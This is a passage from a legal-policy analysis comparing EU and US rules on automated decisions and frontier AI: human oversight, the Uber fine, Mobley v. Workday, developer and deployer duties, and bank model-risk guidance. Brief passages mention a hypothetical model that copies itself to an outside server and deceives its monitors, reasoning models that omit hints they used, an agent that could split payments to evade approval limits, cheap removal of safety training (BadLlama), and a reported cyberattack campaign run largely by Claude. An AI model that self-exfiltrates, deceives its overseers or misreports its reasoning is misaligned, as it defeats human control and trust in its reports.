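*Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues that publishing information does not make anyone accountable unless readers can understand it and act on it. It warns that disclosure can overwhelm readers with detail, and that seeing inside a system does not give people power over it. Edwards and Veale had similarly argued in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017) that an individual right to an explanation can create an illusion of control, because most people lack the time and expertise to use one.

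Both criticisms have some force, but explanations and public reports fail for different reasons. The refused borrower can act on one fact, that a debt in her file isn't hers, without understanding the model. A member of the public who reads that a developer considers its biological risk acceptable can't do anything comparable. But an attorney general can investigate whether the statement is true, and a large customer can refuse to buy the model. How useful a transparency report is therefore depends mostly on whether readers like these use it.

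## Human review and human oversight

An explanation is of little use to someone who was refused a loan unless somebody can change the decision. Lawmakers often call this power human oversight, but the term covers four different tools.

| Tool | What it requires | In automated-decision rules | In frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on solely automated decisions | A person takes part before the decision takes effect | GDPR, Article 22 | None |
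| Right to human review | A person reconsiders the decision if asked | GDPR, Article 22; Colorado's 2026 act | None |
| Duty to design for oversight | The developer builds the system so that people can supervise it | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Only indirectly, through frontier AI frameworks |
| Power to stop | Someone can shut the system down | Part of Article 14 | SB 1047, vetoed |

A company can have one of these without the others. For example, a bank with an excellent appeals desk may still break the ban if nobody looks at refusals before the bank sends them.

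### What "solely" means

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the ban on solely automated decisions to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from basing judgements of human behaviour solely on automated processing. A 1995 EU directive extended the idea to other decisions, and Article 22 of the GDPR replaced that directive's version.

EU data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody objects. Under their guidelines, a token check does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. Zwenne (2022) notes in lecture slides on profiling that a decision is not solely automated if software only makes a recommendation and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account. The Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance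 added that reviewers must overrule the software when the case calls for it.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 2023, in a case drivers brought against Uber. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the drivers' alleged fraud before it deactivated their accounts. The court found that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than symbolic.

When humans review only some cases, the rest are still decided automatically. Advice on tax returns published by the Dutch senate, the Eerste Kamer (2024), treats choosing which returns to check by hand as itself a decision based on profiling. If software then sets the tax on the other returns, those taxpayers have received automated decisions with legal effect, which need a basis in law.

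### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far under Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their Uber income while deactivated. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

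France's data protection authority, CNIL, also worked on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that the deactivations counted as automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority therefore did not have to decide how much human involvement would have been enough, so the ruling offers little guidance to a company whose staff glance at each case.

Uber has stopped the practices but is appealing. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The fine works out at about €6.5 million for each of those drivers, but the count leaves out other years and every suspension for suspected fraud. Uber said the fraud suspensions were usually brief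 and did not deny that software imposed them. The finding on those suspensions therefore looks harder to overturn on the facts, although Uber could still argue that a short loss of income is not a significant effect.

The authority calculated the fine from Uber's turnover. The fine is about 1.85% of the 2025 figure, and the legal maximum is 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The final amount could be much lower. Courts have annulled, or companies are still contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines.

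### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the AI Omnibus that delayed the high-risk rules. The article would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, instead of beginning with a right not to be subject to them. The three existing exceptions would remain, but the contract exception would apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise", in the wording reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

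At present, a driver in a case like Uber's can argue that automated deactivation is not necessary for the contract because a member of staff could have made the decision. That argument would fail under the Commission's wording, but Uber would still have had to show that the deactivation itself was necessary and offer human review afterwards.

Member governments have moved away from the Commission's proposed change to Article 22. The Council's first compromise dropped it, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that wants the whole package rejected. A later draft's preamble again referred to a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament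 expects to settle its own in February 2027, KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports. The current Article 22 therefore stays in force for now, and the Commission's version could still return in negotiations.

Britain has already made a similar change. Since February 2026, it has allowed organisations to make significant automated decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

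### Designing for oversight and reconsidering decisions

From December 2027, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to build systems for the uses listed in Annex III so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar control. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

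A separate article of the AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 concerns what an overseer is able to do, but sets no minimum for how often she does it. A hiring tool could comply even if the recruiter never opened a rejected file. Her employer might then break Article 22 of the GDPR while using a product that fully met the AI Act's design rules.

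Colorado's 2026 act uses the phrase "meaningful human review" for its right to reconsideration. That right extends only as far as is commercially reasonable, so an employer that has rejected 5,000 applicants may argue that it cannot reopen every file. Under the narrow standard in the state's draft rules, human review before a decision may take that decision outside the act, which would remove the right.

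People must also know about a right to review before they can use it. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision, PPC Land reports.

### How well people correct machines

These rules rest on the assumption that a person who checks a machine will catch its mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and tested that assumption against existing research. The policies variously restricted solely automated decisions, protected officials' discretion to overrule software, or required officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. They defer to bad advice, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the result worse. He argues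 that oversight rules can do harm by making flawed software seem safe to adopt and shifting the blame for its errors onto front-line staff.

Experiments with language models, or simulations of them, have found similar results. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates for 16 occupations with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose equally qualified candidates of different races at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. The jobs were not real, and professional recruiters might do better, but hiring laws give human reviewers essentially the same task.

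Training does not reliably prevent automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of AI training. Half saw ordinary ChatGPT advice, and the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic accuracy and the second about 73%. The study is small, but it suggests that warning overseers about automation bias will not be enough to meet the purpose of Article 14.

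People can add something in the right conditions. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people alone outperformed the AI, and to hurt where the AI was better. A loan officer may know things about a local employer that a scoring model doesn't take into account. Someone checking a frontier model's work in virology will increasingly be worse at the task than the model.

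Green would require government agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and to submit it to public review, before they adopt an algorithm. This is a demanding standard, but some of the evidence is easy to collect. For example, a bank could add 50 files with known errors to its officers' normal work and count how many they correct. Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 expressly requires such a test.

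### From safeguard to part of the harm

Human oversight has a different role in the state frontier laws, which use its absence to help define which harms count as catastrophic. The statutes do not require anyone to review a model's individual outputs.

The Illinois General Assembly's text covers a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", if the harm is large enough. California's and New York's definitions match it on this point. The wording comes from SB 1047, whose definition of critical harm covered certain conduct by a model acting with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Article 22 is therefore an unlikely source, despite the similar idea. Changing "limited" to "no meaningful" also narrowed the category, since a model under light supervision could fit the SB 1047 wording but not the later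 one.

Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to attack a power company, and reads and approves each step the model proposes. He understands the attack and has full authority to stop it, so his oversight is meaningful by the standards of the Article 22 guidelines. Under the narrower wording, the attack would then fall outside this part of the definition, even if it caused $2 billion in damage. SB 1047 avoided this odd result by covering attacks on critical infrastructure separately, whether or not a person supervised the model.

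Real attacks can fall between the two extremes. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model in attacks on about thirty organisations. The model did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign. The statutes don't make clear whether this much human involvement is meaningful oversight, or whether oversight by an attacker should count. A court could reasonably hold that legislators meant supervision that might prevent the harm. Until a court does so, a cautious developer will assess both kinds of attack.

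Developers must also report loss of control as a critical safety incident, but in Illinois it counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the act does not define the term. If a model copied itself to an outside server and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report it as loss of control. The same event might still count as deception of the developer if the model had misled its monitors, and deception can be reportable without injury.

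### The power to stop a model

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to promptly halt the training and all copies of the model under their control, including modified ones. Developers would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether a sudden one could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a way to cut off a customer's covered model.

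A person needs to know less to stop a model than to correct it. The overseer of a hiring tool has to know which applicant deserved the interview, whereas someone who shuts down a frontier model needs only good reason to think that something is badly wrong. A shutdown power also works when the model has no fixed use and there is no identifiable victim. Its main limit is that it depends on control of the model, and the bill did not cover downloaded or stolen copies. A shutdown also cuts off every customer at once, which gives the company a strong reason to wait for more evidence.

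None of the three enacted state laws requires a shutdown capability. A large developer can choose whether to include a shutdown plan in its frontier AI framework, but must follow the plan if it does.

### Reviewing an agent

Frontier models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks by taking one action after another. Suppose an agent that manages a company's accounts takes 3,000 steps an hour, such as opening an invoice, searching a database or drafting a payment. A person who needs 30 seconds to check each step can check 120 an hour, so the company would need 25 reviewers to keep up with one agent. By contrast, a recruiter who spends five minutes on each of 200 applications finishes in about 17 hours.

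The basic argument against case-by-case review is that it cannot scale. Adding reviewers would not fully solve this, because a single step often reveals little. An agent that steals money may do so through a hundred steps that each look like ordinary bookkeeping.

The company could let software choose which steps a person sees. Suppose that 30 of the agent's 30,000 steps in ten hours are dangerous, and that the software catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewer receives 27 real warnings and about 300 false ones, while three dangerous steps go ahead without review. Because more than nine in ten warnings are false, she may start to approve everything after a few hours. The Dutch advice on tax returns applies here too, because in choosing which steps to show her, the software also decides that the rest go ahead.

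Another reply is to require approval only for high-stakes actions. The company might let the agent read and draft freely, but make it wait for a person before it pays more than €10,000, deletes records or installs software. If that produces ten requests an hour, the reviewer has six minutes for each. This needs several things to work:

- Somebody must list the high-stakes actions in advance, which is possible for an accounts department but not for every use of a general-purpose model.
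- The agent must be unable to perform those actions without approval, or to avoid the limit by splitting one payment into several.
- The reviewer must have a reliable record of the earlier steps. A summary by the agent itself may leave out the important part, just as the reasoning models in Anthropic's experiment often failed to mention the hint they had used.
- She must have enough knowledge to judge the request, and must not be penalised for slowing the work down.

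Developers are working on technical controls, such as automated monitoring and limits on what a model can access, that can reduce how much people have to review.

Only the company using the agent can make most of these arrangements, because the developer does not know which payments are unusual for that business. The developer can provide supporting features, such as a setting that makes the agent pause, much as those who build high-risk systems are expected to do under Article 14.

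Human review can also apply to the decision to release a model. This scales much better, since a small group can spend weeks on the evidence and decide once for millions of users. Large developers must already describe such a review in their frameworks. But the Illinois act does not require the reviewers to be independent of those who profit from the release, or to have the authority to refuse it. Under the test that European regulators apply to a loan officer, review by a committee without that authority is not meaningful. The committee would also need to repeat its review whenever the model gains a significant new ability to act, for example through tools that customers connect to it.

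## Dividing duties between developers and deployers

Automated-decision rules put most of their duties on the deployer, because it makes the decision about a person, while frontier laws put almost all of theirs on the developer. For example, the loan officer who reviews a refusal works for the deployer, but the committee that reviews a model's release works for the developer.

### Controllers, lenders and employers

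The GDPR separates the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, from the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A bank that pays a software company to run its loan model is the controller, and the software company is normally a processor. The bank must justify the automated decision, explain it and offer human review. The software company must follow the bank's documented instructions, keep the data secure and help the bank respond to applicants. If the software company uses the loan files for its own purposes, such as training its next model, it becomes a controller for that use.

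When both companies are responsible for the same damage, an applicant can claim all of it from either one, and the company that pays can recover the other's share. But a processor is responsible only if it broke one of the GDPR's rules for processors or departed from its instructions, so a software company that runs the bank's badly designed model as instructed may owe the applicant nothing.

American statutes name the decision-maker more directly. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act binds creditors, meaning those who regularly take part in decisions to lend. Title VII binds employers, employment agencies and unions. UC Today's *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature* notes that employment discrimination law has historically targeted employers rather than their vendors. That made sense when managers decided what to do with the results of a vendor's typing test, but it makes less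 sense when a vendor's software ranks 5,000 applicants and nobody opens most of the files. The EU court dealt with a similar problem in *SCHUFA* by treating the credit agency's score as the decision.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American court is considering another way to hold the supplier liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software and that all of them rejected him.

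Workday never employed Mobley or considered doing so, but the federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination all define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley argues that rejecting applicants is an employer's job, and that a company that takes over part of that job becomes the employer's agent for that part. If so, Workday is liable for discrimination in its screening just as the employer would be.

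In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed Mobley's claim to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of employers. She distinguished Workday's software, which allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, from a spreadsheet that only applies an employer's own criteria. One of Mobley's rejections came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read his application. She rejected his alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency. Courts assume at this stage that the allegations are true, so she did not find that Workday was an agent or that it had discriminated.

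Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim, a step that requires little evidence. Workday had objected that its tools could work differently for each customer, for instance if a tool trained itself on that employer's staff. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Lin did not think this should stop the applicants from proceeding together, because they all claimed to have lost the chance to compete on equal terms. By Workday's count, employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the relevant period.

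In June 2026, Lin widened the case by ruling that California's discrimination law could cover people outside the state who applied for jobs outside it, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters (Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026)). She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history.

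The case has not reached trial. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify nationwide classes. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that customers switch on and configure the features, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that no evidence shows the software scored most of the people who joined. Workday also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a challenged feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison proves little, since most job applications fail anyway. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

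The plaintiffs are struggling partly because they lack data. According to Workday, their expert did not analyse age because the records they obtained don't include it. Workday says that it rigorously tests its products for harm to protected groups, but Law360 reported in June 2026 that a federal judge had ruled the company's bias-testing data privileged. The developer can therefore withhold what may be the best evidence about its product from the plaintiffs.

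Even if Mobley won, most frontier developers would be less likely than Workday to be held liable. Workday sells software for screening applicants, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model has not agreed to screen anyone, and its terms may forbid using the model that way. A company that builds a hiring product on the model would be much closer to Workday's position.

### Colorado's division of fault

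Colorado's 2026 act settles part of this question. It drops the earlier duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and relies on existing state discrimination law, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The text from the Colorado General Assembly makes clear that both developers and deployers may be liable under that law when software materially influences a discriminatory decision. The court divides fault between them.

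Suppose an applicant wins $200,000, and the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the software's developer 30%. The employer owes $140,000 and the developer $60,000. The act itself does not make either liable for the other's share, though the GDPR can. If the developer has gone bankrupt, the applicant may lose that $60,000 unless other Colorado law lets her collect it from the employer.

A developer is liable only for uses that it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. If it sells software for ranking warehouse workers and a landlord uses the scores to choose tenants, only the landlord is liable. This gives developers a reason to describe their products narrowly.

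The definition of a developer includes a company that makes a component for decision-making software, if the company actually knows that somebody has built the component into such software. It also includes anyone who deliberately changes a tool's use so that the tool starts to influence consequential decisions. The tool's original developer then no longer counts as its developer. A frontier developer will usually fall outside the definition unless it offers its model for uses such as hiring or lending.

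The act also voids contract clauses that make one party cover liability for the other's discrimination (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). Otherwise a large vendor could accept its 30% share in court and then make a small customer pay it. Companies may still insure themselves, and a developer may still have the customer cover claims over uses the developer never intended, if it gave the customer the documents the act requires.

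### Providers and deployers in the EU

The AI Act's high-risk rules put more responsibility on the developer, which the Act calls the provider. From December 2027, a company that sells recruitment software will have to manage the software's risks, test it and document it. An employer that uses the software will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

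A deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for ranking job candidates has changed the chatbot's purpose in this way, so it takes on the provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider must then give the employer information and technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

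### Frontier laws and the customer

The US state frontier laws bind only developers. They also use the word "deploy" differently from Colorado's law. In the Illinois General Assembly's text, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A bank that runs the model on its own loan files is a deployer in Colorado, but it does not deploy the model under the Illinois definition.

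Under these laws, developers owe no direct duties to their customers. Customers can read the transparency report like anyone else, and in Illinois they will be able to read a redacted audit report. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) leaves open whether these audits will affect companies that sell tools built on the audited models. A cautious customer might prefer a model with a clean audit, but the audit won't measure how well the model reads a loan file.

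The EU AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models binds developers and requires them to give information to the companies that build on their models. Developers must explain a model's capabilities and limits and supply the details listed in Annex XII: the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and size, the form and length of its inputs and outputs, what a builder needs to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training data. Annex XII does not include the results of the developer's safety tests, which go to the AI Office.

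### When a modifier becomes a developer

Many customers fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further on their own examples. With enough further training, the result is in effect a new model, and the law has to specify who is responsible for it.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. The guidelines treat exceeding this threshold as a sign that the modification has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only its modification.

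The 10^26 threshold in the US state laws applies to the total computation used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25:

EU: (2 × 10^25) / (9 × 10^25) = 22%

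US: (9 × 10^25) + (2 × 10^25) = 1.1 × 10^26

In the EU the second company stays under a third, so the first remains the only provider. In the United States the total exceeds 10^26, so the result is a frontier model. Other figures can reverse the outcome:

| Original training | Further training | Share of original | New provider in the EU? | Total | Frontier model in the US? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
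| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 22% | No | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 9 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^25 | 44% | Yes | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 40% | Yes | 4.2 × 10^25 | No |

It is less clear whether the second company in the example is a frontier developer. Illinois defines one as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the threshold. The second company qualifies if the first company's training counts towards the threshold, but not if only its own 2 × 10^25 operations count. On that narrower reading, the model has no frontier developer, because the first company stopped at 9 × 10^25. California's definition favours the narrower reading because it refers to the computing power that the person has used or intends to use.

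The broader reading also has a result that legislators probably did not intend. A small firm that spent an afternoon fine-tuning a model already above the threshold would become a frontier developer. It would have to report critical safety incidents and, if it supplied a substantially modified version to others, publish a transparency report.

SB 1047 divided these duties more clearly. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have stayed responsible for taking precautions against harm from modified versions. The state laws that were enacted include neither rule.

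Both the European and the American measures miss cheap changes that make a model more dangerous. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities. This took far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model, so under the EU guideline someone who did this would probably not become a provider.

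### Models that anyone can download

Fine-tuning of this kind is easiest when the developer has published the model's weights. The Illinois definition of "deploy" clearly covers such a release, since it includes making a model available for modification or copying. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report, as it would for a closed model. After the release, the developer can report only the incidents it hears about.

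The EU exempts developers of open-source models from informing those who build on them, but these developers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and they lose the exemption if they charge for the model. From December 2027, the maker of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access. This rule exempts open-source components other than general-purpose models. It isn't clear how a maker that downloads such a model from a website would get the developer to sign an agreement.

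A licence can also move the developer's duties to another company. If the developer has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Commission's guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU as the model's provider. The company would then have to document the model's training, even though it took no part in it.

### Who can prevent the harm

The case for putting duties on developers is that, before release, only they can test the model without its safeguards, change its training or delay the launch. Customers of a closed model see only its answers. Testing by the developer is also cheaper overall. Workday says more than 11,500 organisations use its software, so one good test by the company could save many of them from repeating the work.

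The objection to holding developers responsible is that only the deployer knows how the model is being used. Whether an answer is an error often depends on the task, the instructions and the people involved. Workday makes this argument when it says that its customers configure the features. A developer responsible for every use might forbid the sensitive ones, even where the model would do some good. Customers might also take less care if someone else were always liable for their mistakes.

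The case for developer duties is much stronger for catastrophic risk than for decisions about individuals. When a user asks for help with a virus, there may be no deployer except the user, who should not be relied on to assess safety. When a model is used for decisions about individuals, the objection to developer duties is stronger because a deployer can compare the results with its own records. Publishing the weights strengthens the case for developer duties because the developer has only one chance to test the model before copies spread. It also strengthens the objection, because anyone with the skill and computing power can then test and retrain the model, which makes it harder to blame the developer for what a particular customer has built.

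### A hospital's triage tool

Suppose a hospital in Colorado builds a triage tool on a closed frontier model. The hospital writes the instructions and connects the model to its patient records, but does not fine-tune it. The tool reads a nurse's notes on each emergency patient and suggests how urgently the patient needs a doctor. It works well for chest pain but underrates heart attacks that begin with nausea and tiredness. These are more common among women than men, and a woman with those symptoms waits two hours.

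The hospital could have found this problem by running the tool on the records of 50 men and 50 women who had been heart attack patients. If the tool rated 45 of the men and 33 of the women as urgent, it missed 10% of the men and 34% of the women. The developer could not easily have run the same test, because it had neither the hospital's instructions nor its records.

No frontier law required the test, since one delayed heart attack is far below a catastrophic risk.

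Colorado's 2026 act does not fill the gap, because the exemption that could cover Ball's dentist would normally cover the hospital too. The exemption also extends to contractors that handle patient data for such providers, which could include the model's developer. It does not apply to the act's liability section, so a court could still divide fault for sex discrimination between the hospital and the developer. But the developer would owe nothing if it had never offered its model for triage. The act also excludes medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration oversees. The agency might regard the tool as one, though its rules are mainly designed for products that companies sell. A federal rule from 2024 came closer. It required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify care tools that use traits such as sex as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination, but it did not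 prescribe a test like this one.

In the EU, the hospital would have clearer duties. Annex III lists emergency triage, so from December 2027 a hospital that builds such a tool for its own use will be both its provider and deployer. It will have to test the tool's accuracy before use and monitor it afterwards.

| Task | Who is best placed | Colorado's act and the US state frontier laws | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
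|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for help with weapons | Developer | Large developer, under its framework | Developer, if the model has systemic risk |
| Tell the hospital about the model's limits | Developer | Nobody, apart from the public transparency report | Developer |
| Test the finished tool on patient records | Hospital | Nobody | Hospital |
| Tell the hospital when the model changes | Developer | Nobody, though a substantial change requires a new public report | Developer, which must keep its information up to date |
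| Check whether the model's training data covers women's symptoms well | Developer | Nobody | Nobody |

The American gap can reopen even if the hospital tests the tool carefully at first. If the developer updates the model in March, the results of the hospital's January tests may no longer hold. Colorado requires developers to notify deployers of material updates, but the health exemption and the limit to marketed uses would each probably remove that duty in this case.

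The hospital still has a reason to test, because the woman could sue it for negligence over the delay. To blame the tool, she would first have to learn that software helped set her place in the queue, and Colorado's general notice about advanced technologies need not include that information.

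## Model risk management, registration and incident reports

Bank supervisors have examined companies' models for decades. A large American bank that built a loan tool similar to the hospital's triage tool would have expected its regulator to ask for test results, whereas nobody had to test the triage tool on patient records. Frontier laws use some of bank supervisors' methods when they require developers to describe their internal governance, register with a state agency and report incidents.

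### How bank supervisors oversee models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance called SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. Model risk is the danger of bad decisions, either because the model is wrong or because somebody uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. The guidance has four main parts:

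- Inventory: the bank lists its models, including those under development and those it has recently retired.
- Independent validation: people who neither built the model nor use it, and have no stake in the answer, check whether it works.
- Effective challenge: informed critics look for a model's limits and can get it changed.
- Continued monitoring: the bank reviews each model at least once a year and compares its estimates with what actually happened.

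*Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), from the US deposit insurer, the FDIC, explains that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A validator has the wrong incentives if their bonus rises with the number of loans, lacks competence if they can't follow the statistics, and lacks influence if the lending department can ignore their reports. The FDIC doesn't expect a model's users to make up for a weak validator, since they seldom question a result that favours them.

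Back-testing compares a model's estimates with outcomes, as the bank in the earlier loan example could do with defaults. If 450 of 10,000 borrowers default when the model predicted 300, the validator has to find out whether the model was wrong or the economy changed. If a bank lacks the data to back-test, SR 11-7 tells it to pay more attention to the model's limits, inform senior management of them and consider restricting the model's use.

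### The 2026 replacement and generative AI

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with the OCC and the FDIC on 17 April 2026, replaced SR 11-7. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the four parts but loosens them. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets. They no longer ask for a yearly review of every model, and they judge validation by its rigour rather than by the validators' place in the organisation. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validating it. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

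The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Oddly, it covers a bank that scores loans with a simple statistical model until the bank replaces that model with a frontier model. Credit law still applies after the switch, and the agencies expect the bank to choose suitable controls itself. The agencies also planned to ask for public comment on how banks use AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

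The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which covers generative and agentic AI in activities such as lending, payments and fraud detection. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying each use by its potential consequences, how much agency the bank gives the system and how much human oversight there is, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. Frontier laws do nearly the opposite when they use training compute to decide which models to cover.

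Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new requirements or expectations for banks. The framework describes what a bank "may" do, such as keep an inventory that records each system's owner, limits and monitoring. State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group published a guide for examiners in September, with questions, documents and risk tiers.

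### Internal governance in frontier laws

A frontier AI framework covers some of the same ground as a bank's model risk policy, including testing, internal review and governance.

| | 2011 bank guidance | 2026 bank guidance | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of models | In use, in development and recently retired | Common practice, with flexible contents | No list, but a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model |
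| Who checks a model | People with no part in building or using it | People with "sufficient independence" | Developer describes its use of outside evaluators; no independence rule for internal reviewers |
| Regular review | Each model, at least yearly | Depends on the model | The framework, yearly |
| Comparison with real outcomes | Yes | Yes, by methods that suit the model and data | Not required |
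| If the company ignores it | Examiners could object | No criticism for that alone | Penalties if a large developer breaks its own framework |

Frontier developers have more freedom to decide what their internal rules contain than banks had in 2011, but they are more firmly bound by those rules. An attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework, whereas examiners no longer enforce the bank guidance.

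The frontier AI rules seem to resemble SR 11-7 without borrowing from it. The Illinois General Assembly's text uses neither "model risk" nor "effective challenge", and its list of framework topics follows the promises that companies made in Seoul. The EU's Code of Practice is closer to banking practice. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter must assign separate responsibility for managing systemic risk, monitoring it and giving the board assurance about it, and the Code suggests the head of internal audit for the last role. Banks have long divided risk management in this way, but so have many other large companies, so general corporate practice is a likelier source than SR 11-7.

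The state laws include none of SR 11-7's three conditions, which are independence, authority and competence. They do not require a developer's internal reviewers to know enough to dispute the test results.

### New York's frontier office

New York has borrowed from financial regulation more directly, by putting frontier models under a financial regulator. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division. The amended act sends them to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The department already handles confidential filings and writes technical rules, including a 2017 cybersecurity regulation for the firms it supervises, but it is less clear how much expertise it has in frontier models.

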